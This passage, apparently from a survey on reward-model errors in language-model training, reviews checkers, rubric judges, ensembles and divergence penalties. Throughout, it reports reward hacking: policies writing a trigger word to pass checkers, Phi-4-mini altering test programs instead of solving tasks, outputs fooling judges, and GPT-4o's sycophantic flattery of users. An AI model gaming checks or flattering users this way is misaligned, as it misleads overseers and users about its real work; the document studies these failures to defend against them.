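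In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO and a rule-based checker to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with no previous instruction training. The model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 41.0 to 55.0, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 0.3% to 15.3%.

Gains like these are the main objection to step 5 of the argument, which says that better scoring yields better answers in reasoning. If a short program can produce them, progress in reasoning doesn't require better reward models. The objection holds for problems with answer keys. But the checker is still a scorer, and the policy learns from whatever it accepts. The checker also can't score answers to a new question whose answer nobody knows, so best-of-n there still needs a vote or a learned score.

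Checkers make mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of their effects. As in the section on best-of-n, suppose a checker accepts correct outputs with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. If the errors are random, a correct response receives on average t − f more reward than a wrong one, and that difference sets the speed of learning. Random errors can therefore do less harm in training than in repeated sampling, where accuracy depends on the ratio t/f. For example, a checker with t = 1 and f = 5% retains 95% of the training signal. Random errors also don't consistently reward any particular kind of wrong solution, so they largely cancel over many updates.

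The experiments in the survey broadly agree with the formula. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Reversing half of them makes t equal f, and the model then learned nothing. There are exceptions, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed with 30% reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found in a separate study that random errors lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points under a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training.

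Errors that the policy can trigger are far more harmful. Egashira and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, built arithmetic tasks with a checker that also accepted any response containing the word "python". The trained policy solved 0.6% of the tasks, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. A policy that always writes the trigger gets a reward of 1 whether its answer is right or wrong, so t − f is zero for everything it writes and the reward no longer favors correct answers. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it offered too little advantage over solving the tasks.

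Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, show how quickly this can happen. In a preliminary study, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a deliberate loophole. The proxy reward rose to about 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. If the policy can alter the test program, it may skip the task entirely. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Phi-4-mini cheated this way in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the tasks.

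### What the checkers get wrong

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three checkers on responses labelled by GPT-4o, after confirming that its labels agreed closely with human ones. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of the correct answers. A checker may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90°. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger policies and on harder problems, and one rejected more than 40% of correct answers to general science questions.

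Seemingly trivial settings make a large difference to how many correct answers a checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct rewritings. False rejections can distort a policy's behaviour even though they don't reward wrong answers. One policy switched to Chinese under a checker that rejected correct answers in English.

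Language models can recognise equivalent answers better than fixed rules can. Huang, Zeng and colleagues therefore built a hybrid in which a small reasoning model reviews only the answers that the rules reject. Training with this hybrid raised the policy's average score to 57.3, 2.3 points higher than with rules alone, but took 25.7% longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify. Either rules or a model-based checker is adequate for competition problems with numerical answers.

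The researchers then trained the small reviewing model to judge answers. It recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, but the policy learned to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward and GPT-4o's verdicts diverged at about step 450. The trained checker was more accurate on stored responses than the original but easier to exploit, and accuracy had similarly failed to predict the collapse under RRM-32B.

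Such weaknesses are widespread among checkers that write out their reasoning. These checkers wrongly accepted empty or garbled responses in up to 77.9% of cases, whereas checkers that give only a verdict were notably more robust. The survey reports another study in which a judge tended to accept responses that were just a stock opening phrase. In training, 94% of the policy's outputs became that phrase. These judges had a reference answer to compare with, so the policy could get responses accepted by disrupting the comparison, without producing a convincing wrong solution.

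Wrong acceptances don't always become more common during training. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the original MBPP tests, which pass some wrong Python programs, inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The wrong programs had no common feature that the policy could learn to reproduce. An error rate measured before training is therefore of little use unless the developer also knows whether the errors follow a pattern.

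### Right answers reached by shortcuts

The reward from an answer checker, like the reward from an answer label, doesn't depend on how the policy reached the answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training therefore doesn't favor a careful derivation over a lucky guess with an invented explanation.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured how often current models reach right answers this way. They count a solution as a shortcut if it replaces an essential step with a guess, a numerical search or a recalled formula and doesn't derive the answer properly. In 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, shortcuts made up between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of each model's correct answers, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0%. Among all solutions,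 right or wrong, shortcuts made up 2.2% on textbook problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

A panel of language models identified the shortcuts, and it agreed with experts 75% of the time. It found 61% of the shortcuts that the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported. This was true in the expert-labelled sample, where 35% of the solutions were shortcuts. But at the same error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts if their true share were below about 30%, so the lowest of the reported figures could be too high.

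The definition is also stricter than some developers need. One model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, and did so by estimating the sixth root and testing nearby numbers. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory, but multiplying the six primes proves the answer correct. A developer who wants right answers would be happy to reward this solution. The same developer would have reason not to reward a recalled formula that happens to fit, because that habit will produce wrong answers on other problems.

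When three strong models were told to avoid shortcuts and allowed to decline to answer, their overall accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had depended on shortcuts.

The study examined finished models, so it doesn't show that training with answer checkers caused the shortcuts. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini Pro used fewer shortcuts as their accuracy improved. Claude Opus did too until version 4.8, which used more than its predecessor.

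### What formal proof checking settles

Formal languages such as Lean allow a much stricter check of proofs. The policy writes each inference in a form that a small program, the kernel, can verify mechanically. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Persuasive wording can't affect the result, and the check avoids the errors of judgement that a learned scorer makes when reading a proof in ordinary language.

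The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a careless translation can change a problem without any visible error. A translation can also contain contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five sets of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings included empty statements, which are trivial to prove, and faulty statements that can't be proven.

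Translation matters even more when a program does it during training. In JURY-RL, another system in the survey, the policy's most common answer is translated into a formal statement, and the system rewards that answer only if it finds a proof. With three models, this worked about as well as training on known answers (an average of 35.40 against 35.56 in one case). But only 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct, even though the kernel had verified every proof. A failed search doesn't show that an answer is wrong either, since the statement may be true but too hard to prove.

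Most research mathematics, and reasoning outside mathematics, may be difficult or impossible to state formally. DeepSeekMath-V2 instead uses a learned judge for proofs in ordinary language.

### Gains from random rewards

The results in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) challenge the claim more directly than the success of answer checkers does. Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewards with no information about quality had apparently produced nearly three quarters of the improvement from correct ones. If that were typical, the scorer's reliability would hardly matter.

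Random rewards improved Qwen models, but Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. Replies to this finding disagree about why Qwen improved.

The original explanation is that GRPO usually discards any further incentive to raise a token's probability once it has grown by 20% in one round. A token at 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% never does, since 108% is impossible. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit restrains increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, so training strengthens the model's existing habits. One of Qwen2.5-Math's habits is reasoning in computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.

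A second reply is that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that the effect of the 20% limit is too small to teach anything and that random rewards mainly change how varied the policy's outputs are. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and maintains that its training data don't overlap with Qwen's. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that existing ability matters. Its researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 on meaningless strings of tokens with random rewards, and final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an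 instruction to solve a mathematics problem. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The reward contained no information, so the difference must have come from what the instruction drew out of the model.

The results with random rewards refute a literal reading of the claim, because they show that a policy can improve without an informative scorer. They don't show that it can improve beyond what the model could already do. They also cast doubt on experiments that credit a reward model with gains on old problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and the PURE results rely partly on the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH-500. A comparison run with random rewards would show how much of a reported gain came from the scorer.

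### Rubrics and other substitutes for an answer key

Many useful tasks, such as medical advice or an essay, have no final answer to compare. Developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. A language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or not, and a common formula for the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

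Suppose a good reply about chest pain should recommend urgent care (weight 5), ask how long the pain has lasted (2) and avoid jargon (1). A reply that does only the last two earns 3/8. The separate marks make the reward easier to inspect than a single learned score, but each mark is still a model's judgement.

Rubrics can guide training well. Gupta and Joshi's checklist judge trained better policies than specialised reward models, even though it was less accurate on RewardBench. These gains clearly depend on the rubric's content, unlike Qwen2.5-Math's gains from random rewards. In one 2026 experiment, replacing the criteria with their opposites reduced the policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9. In another, rubrics written with access to a reference answer led to a score of 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without one.

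Policies also learn to exploit the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), whose study the survey covers, compared a weak judge with a panel of frontier models. Before training, the weak judge wrongly marked 10.3% of unmet medical criteria as met. As training continued, the share of newly credited criteria that were actually unmet rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but even a strong judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out what makes a reply good. Judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's replies to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

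Policies exploit some weaknesses sooner than others, depending on how easy they are to discover. When researchers planted eight biases in rubric judges, policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A short trial run could therefore miss a fault that a longer one would expose.

If a prompt has a correct answer but no answer key, the policy's own majority answer can be used as the key. The rewards may be fairly accurate even when the majority is wrong. In one case, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority and correctly received no reward. This method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9 to 40.2, though the same cautions about old problems and that model apply. In longer training on larger sets, every reward that relied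 only on the policy's own judgement eventually led to collapse. In one such run, reward accuracy fell from 80% to 48% in about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

Judges that reason before scoring don't necessarily solve the problem. In a 2026 comparison that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies hacked non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well even with the stronger gold judge that the researchers used to measure true quality, but they did so by writing outputs that fooled it too. One of these policies won 89.6% of its comparisons on a public creative-writing test that also uses a language model as judge.

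## Trials of remedies for reward-model error

Policies that gained reward without improving did so mainly by finding outputs whose scores were too high. The remedies address different steps of the argument behind the claim. Ensembles and uncertainty penalties address step 1, the optimiser's reliance on the score alone, by indicating when the score may be unreliable. Divergence penalties address step 2, the move away from the training distribution. Sorting scores into a few levels addresses step 3 by removing small errors before selection can favour them.

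### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same output. If they have learned slightly different rules, they should disagree most about unfamiliar outputs. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance,

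combined score = average − λ · variance

Suppose that good outputs always score 1. One output in ten is bad, and each scorer gives a bad output 0 nine times in ten and mistakenly gives it 4 otherwise. With a single scorer, best-of-100 returns a bad output 63% of the time. Using the lowest score from three scorers whose mistakes are independent reduces this to 1%, because a bad output beats a good one only when all three err. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 does equally well. Scores of 4, 4 and 0 have a mean of 2.67 and a variance of 3.56, so subtracting half the variance gives 0.89, just below the score of a good output. Averaging without a penalty does worse than a single scorer, failing 94% of the time, because one mistaken 4 raises the average to 1.33. If the mistaken score were 2, two scorers would have to err to raise the average above 1, and the failure rate would be 24%.

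If the three scorers always make the same mistakes, all three rules fail 63% of the time, the same as one scorer. The variance is zero for the outputs they misjudge, so it gives no warning. Even a small proportion of shared mistakes matters when n is large. If one mistake in ten is common to all three scorers, selection by the lowest score fails about 10% of the time at n = 100 and about two-thirds of the time at n = 1,000.

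Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and ensembles of five reward models that learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds. In the main experiment, each reward model had 44 million parameters, and a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. At n = 12,500, the ensembles' gold scores were 70% to 75% higher than the average for single reward models. The gold score fell with the plain average, but not with the lowest score or the variance penalty.

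In PPO training, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its members' scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped the decline in performance with no noticeable drawback. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which sacrificed much of the improvement. The members' scores also showed the policy exploiting the average. Their variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the average score alone, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Ensembles still helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. Increasing the ensemble from four members to five made little difference.

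An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to score an output as a single model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a design that needs less computation, in which three small output layers share one 1.3-billion-parameter model. In PPO training, this design reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which giving each member its own small set of trainable weights prevented reward hacking better than separate output layers. Members that share most of their parameters may make most of the same mistakes.

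### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the members of a reward-model ensemble differ. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. Yet on two tasks, Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue, reward models from different pretraining runs picked different best-of-16 outputs more than half the time.

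Combining scores also requires a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't set. If one member's scores were all 10 points lower, that member would always supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

In best-of-n selection of summaries, outputs chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the original policy's outputs 85.3% of the time on average, as scored by a larger reward model. Using an ensemble raised this to 87.3% when the members shared one pretraining run and to 90% when they came from five. Averaging the members' scores generally worked better than taking the lowest. In reinforcement learning, scores from the larger model fell in many runs that used single reward models, but with the five-run ensembles they fell only when the members were the smallest size.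 Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on the same comparisons, showed more reward hacking, so the larger model's scores probably did not reveal all of it.

Several kinds of reward hacking survived even in the most diverse ensembles. About 8% of the helpful replies in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summaries less useful. Every member of the ensemble favoured these changes, so combining their scores couldn't prevent them.

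Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic about ensembles, perhaps partly because their experiment used a gold model's labels, which can't reveal a bias that the gold model shares with the ensemble.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

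A reward model's own internal activity may reveal that an output is unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a second, smaller network to predict the numbers in one of the reward model's hidden layers. Its training examples are ordinary responses from the policy, so it should predict well for similar responses and badly for strange ones. Selection then uses

cautious score = reward-model score − λ · (prediction error)²

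with both parts rescaled to have the same spread. The method needs prompts but no new labels, and the extra computation is similar to that of scoring the output once more.

The experiments used best-of-n with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K (school word problems) but also tested it on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

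| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy there as rising throughout, although their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the other two tests, choosing the most familiar output without using the reward model worked best. This is good evidence for the error signal, but it also means the reward model made selection worse on those tests, and the penalty might help less with a better one.

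Better formatting may account for some of the gain. In one example, a long wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first of 1,000 by reward-model score and 996th after the penalty. In another, a short correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions are multiple choice, so an accuracy of 1.7% is well below chance and suggests that many selected answers had an unusable format. Familiarity is a good guide to format but may be less useful for judging reasoning.

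The penalty works only if the predictor does well on ordinary responses but poorly on unusual ones. Larger predictors matched the reward model's hidden layer more closely, including for unusual responses, and this lowered accuracy. With a predictor trained to match a random network instead of the reward model, the best final accuracy on GSM8K was 74.9%.

Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified linear setting. They consider Huang and colleagues' pessimistic sampling method too conservative because it treats all rare outputs alike. But their own method penalizes unfamiliar outputs, so it may also rank a correct solution below a familiar wrong one when the policy seldom solves the problem. Nobody has yet reported how the method behaves in reinforcement learning, where the policy could learn to write outputs that the predictor wrongly scores as familiar.

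### Uncertainty as a distribution over scores

None of these experiments settles how large a penalty a given amount of uncertainty deserves. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an answer by treating the reward r as a probability distribution instead of one number. The derivation imagines an adversary who can replace the distribution with a worse one, at a price of β per nat of divergence. The average reward plus the price, under the adversary's best choice, is the effective reward:

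effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

When the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², this becomes

μ − σ²/(2β)

The three ensemble rules follow from this formula. It gives the average when β is very large, the lowest score when β is close to zero, and the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) when the scores are normally distributed.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an output 1 and two score it −1. The average is 0.6, but the effective reward is 0.18 for β = 1 and −0.92 for β = 0.05, close to the lowest score. The formula for normally distributed scores is badly wrong for such a split when β is small. At β = 0.05 it gives −5.8, far below any model's score.

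The paper sets β equal to the KL penalty coefficient so that developers have one fewer number to choose, but it acknowledges that the two can differ. The pessimism is also an assumption, since a standard Bayesian treatment of the same objective reverses the sign and gives μ + σ²/(2β), which rewards uncertainty. One reason to prefer the pessimistic version is that optimisation favours outputs that the reward model overrates.

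The formula also requires a good estimate of the variance. With five ensemble members, the typical error in that estimate is 71%. If β = 0.05 and the true standard deviation is 0.3, the penalty should be 0.9 points but could easily come out at 0.3 or 1.5. Uncertainty can also be estimated from a probability distribution over the weights of a single reward model's last layer, which takes less compute than an ensemble because it needs only one pass through the model. Neither method helps when the reward model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* offers theory but no experiments, so the recommended penalty is untested.

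### Ignoring small score differences

When a question has several equally good answers, a reward model will still rank them, and the differences between their scores carry no information. GRPO makes this worse by dividing each response's advantage by the group's standard deviation. Four equally good responses with scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 get advantages of −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, the same as if their scores were 1, 2, 3 and 4. The policy then learns whatever trivial feature separates them.

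*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a reward model's scores with a few levels. The method uses Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the uncertainty in each score: it scores each response four times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units each time, and measures the spread. Two responses can share a level if the probability that their true scores differ by less than Δ is above a threshold p*. Each level's reward is its rank. For example, suppose Δ = 10, p* = 0.8 and each score has a standard deviation of 4. Two responses whose scores are 3 points apart have an 88% chance of lying within Δ, so they can share a level. If the scores are 8 points apart, the chance is 64% and the responses stay in separate levels.

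Merging levels also hides some real differences. On the RewardBench 2 questions with several right answers, the reward model GRM treated 41% of equally good pairs as equal without the method and 79% with it. However, the share of right answers that GRM placed clearly above wrong ones fell from 97% to 83%. Both changes were much smaller for the newer of two Skywork reward models.

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO against four reward models, using two KL coefficients and three runs per setting. Results improved by more than one standard deviation in ten of the 24 comparisons with raw scores, and they count the other 14 as unchanged. One of those 14 was a fall from 51.6% to 33.4% on MATH, where the spread across the three runs was 28 points, so at least one run had probably collapsed. With another reward model, ArmoRM, and the weaker KL penalty, accuracy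 on GSM8K fell from 77.3% before training to below 4%, with or without the remedy.

A stronger KL penalty often worked better than levels. For three of the four reward models, raw scores with a coefficient of 0.05 gave higher accuracy on all three test sets than levels with a coefficient of 0.01. The exception was ArmoRM. At the higher coefficient, its raw scores lowered instruction-following accuracy from 77.5% to 60.0%, while levels raised it to 80.0%. Levels therefore seem most useful when a reward model's small score differences are especially misleading. They don't remove a large bias, because differences well above Δ still affect the reward.

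### Replacing the KL penalty

If keeping the policy close to its starting point does much of the work, the measure of closeness matters. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E over y drawn from π of [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1]

Chi-squared divergence equals the concentration ratio C from the best-of-n theorems, minus 1. It increases far more than KL divergence when a little probability moves onto extremely rare outputs. In the heavy-tail example, the policy has a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

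The case for the new penalty rests on a short proof. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the original policy's outputs, and measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that has mean 0 and variance 1 under the original policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under a new policy is at most √χ². Therefore

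true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

With a correlation of r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 at χ² = 4 guarantees a true gain of almost 0.4, but for a proxy gain of 3 at χ² = 100, the bound allows a true loss of up to 3.75. The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², with a smaller multiple when the correlation is stronger. Estimating the correlation requires some outputs with trusted labels.

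Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties on a language model, using a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. The original policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty (0.27), so most of the benefit came from having either penalty. However, the chi-squared penalty gave more consistent results across runs and worked over a wider range of coefficients.

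The larger gains came from tasks with many steps, where a small change in behaviour can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalising changes in the situations the policy reached, including the patient's glucose levels, cut the shortfall in true reward by about a third, while penalising changes in the chosen doses did not improve on the original policy. The two penalties are the same for a single reply, but they could differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

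A stronger penalty on rare outputs also penalizes rare successes more. If a policy went from solving a problem 2% of the time to writing only correct solutions, √χ² would be 7 and the KL divergence would be 3.9 nats. If it had originally succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, √χ² would be 32, but the KL divergence would be only 6.9 nats. Both penalties apply equally to a rare correct proof and an equally rare convincing mistake.

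### What each remedy requires

The trials differ in how much optimisation they involved and in what a developer would have to add.

| Remedy | Tested in | Models | Requirements | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest or variance-penalised ensemble score | Best-of-n and PPO | Policy of 1.4 billion parameters | About four or five reward models | Good outputs that one member underrates |
| Ensemble from separate pretraining runs | Best-of-n and PPO | Reward models of up to 3 billion | Several pretraining runs | Little, but shared mistakes remain |
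| Penalty on prediction error | Best-of-n only | Policy of 3 billion | A small predictor, prompts and a penalty weight | Correct but unusual outputs |
| Effective reward | No experiments | None | A reliable distribution over scores | Good outputs with overestimated uncertainty |
| Score levels | GRPO | Policy of 8 billion | Two thresholds per reward model, about 15% more training time | Small real differences in quality |
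| Chi-squared penalty | Reinforcement learning | A language model and simulated control tasks | A coefficient | Improvements that are rare under the original policy |

Most of these remedies have at least one setting whose best value depends on true quality. Viswanathan and colleagues needed only 13 hand-labelled prompts to choose their thresholds. Laidlaw and colleagues reported the coefficient for each penalty that gave the best true reward, which a developer can't observe during ordinary training. The variance and chi-squared penalties therefore have a practical advantage, because they work across a wide range of settings.

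None of the methods in the table corrects a preference shared by all the labels, though limits on divergence slow its effects. Five reward models trained on labels that favour long answers will all score long answers much higher than short ones, with little variance between the models. Correcting the preference requires different labels, and retraining on fresh outputs gives labellers a chance to see how the preference has changed the language model's answers.

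## What developers report from their own training

Retraining a reward model on fresh outputs requires a steady supply of labels, which large developers can pay for. Their technical reports and incident accounts describe reward models used in systems far larger than most of those tested in experiments so far. These accounts are weaker evidence than experiments, because a company usually changes many things at once, rarely runs a comparison, and chooses which failures to publish. They are most useful for showing which problems led developers to redesign their training.

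### Fresh comparisons from each new policy

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe how Meta trained a chat model through five successive versions. Annotators supplied comparisons in weekly batches, more than a million in all, and the work followed a loop:

1. Annotators wrote prompts, compared two answers from the current chat models, and marked which was better and by how much.
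2. The researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones and retrained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.
3. The policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answers that the reward models scored highest. For the last version they also used PPO.
4. The new policy supplied answers for the next batch of comparisons.

Meta returned to the annotators each time because, according to the paper, a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on outputs from a policy it hasn't seen. Meta was in effect scheduling annotation around distribution shift. But the paper presents the degradation as a known risk and doesn't measure it by scoring a new policy's outputs with an old reward model.

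Any decline in the reward model's reliability would have been difficult to measure. The helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. Agreement was 80.7% when annotators had called one answer significantly better and 54.7% when they saw almost no difference. As the policy improved, annotators saw almost no difference in more of the pairs, so accuracy on new batches could fall even if the reward model was as good as before.

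Meta also used the strength of each preference in training, by subtracting a margin m from the score gap in the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂ − m)))]

With m = 1, the loss is 0.69 when the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the same as for a tie without the margin. The reward model therefore has to separate clearly different answers by more than it separates close ones.

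To check for overoptimization, the researchers also scored the successive policies with a second reward model, trained on public comparisons. The two models' scores did not diverge, and the researchers suggested that the repeated updates might be preventing it. They did not test this, since every run used fresh comparisons. The third version, which learned only from the second version's answers, got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhymes. Meta then brought the best answers from all earlier versions back into the training data.

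The training data can also change a great deal while the policy stays the same. This happened when Lightman and colleagues began choosing convincing wrong solutions for their labellers. The share of labelled solutions that ended in a correct answer fell from 85.1% in the small first phase, before this selection began, to 13.2% in the second.

Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its scorer can adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots. Meta's loop is partly protected against this because people supply the new labels. The protection is weaker if a model does the labelling, and it fails if the people giving feedback consistently prefer the wrong thing.

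### A change in the mix of rewards

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* in April and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* in May.

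According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

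An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights can reverse the outcome. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.6 points above a flattering one, and user ratings put the flattering reply 0.9 points ahead. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply's lead is

0.6(1 − w) − 0.9w = 0.6 − 1.5w

The candid reply's lead in reward over the flattering one is 0.15 at w = 0.3 and −0.15 at w = 0.5. Under the closed-form optimum with β = 0.05, the first setting multiplies the original policy's ratio of candid to flattering probability by about 20, and the second divides it by about 20. The preference reverses even though neither signal has become less accurate. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave its reward signals. It says it believes its explanation, but it reports no training runs that remove one change at a time.

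Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations found no problem, and in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test had the same weakness as a gold model that shares the proxy's errors. If users reward flattery in their ratings, they will probably also prefer a flattering model in a trial, so the trial can't reveal the error. Most cases in the argument for the claim require the policy to reach outputs that differ from the training data, but this one doesn't. The ratings may have favoured agreeable answers from the start, and collecting more ratings of the new model's answers would have repeated the mistake. The expert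 testers were more useful because they judged the replies by a different standard. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let such qualitative concerns block a release.

### Rules for reasoning and learned scores for the rest

DeepSeek avoided learned rewards where it could. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without first training on examples of good reasoning. It was rewarded for giving the correct final answer or passing tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

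DeepSeek reports that it used neither outcome nor process reward models for R1-Zero because it had found that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model would take more computation and complicate the whole process. DeepSeek thus accepted Meta's case for fresh data, and concluded that doing without the reward model would take less computation for problems with checkable answers.

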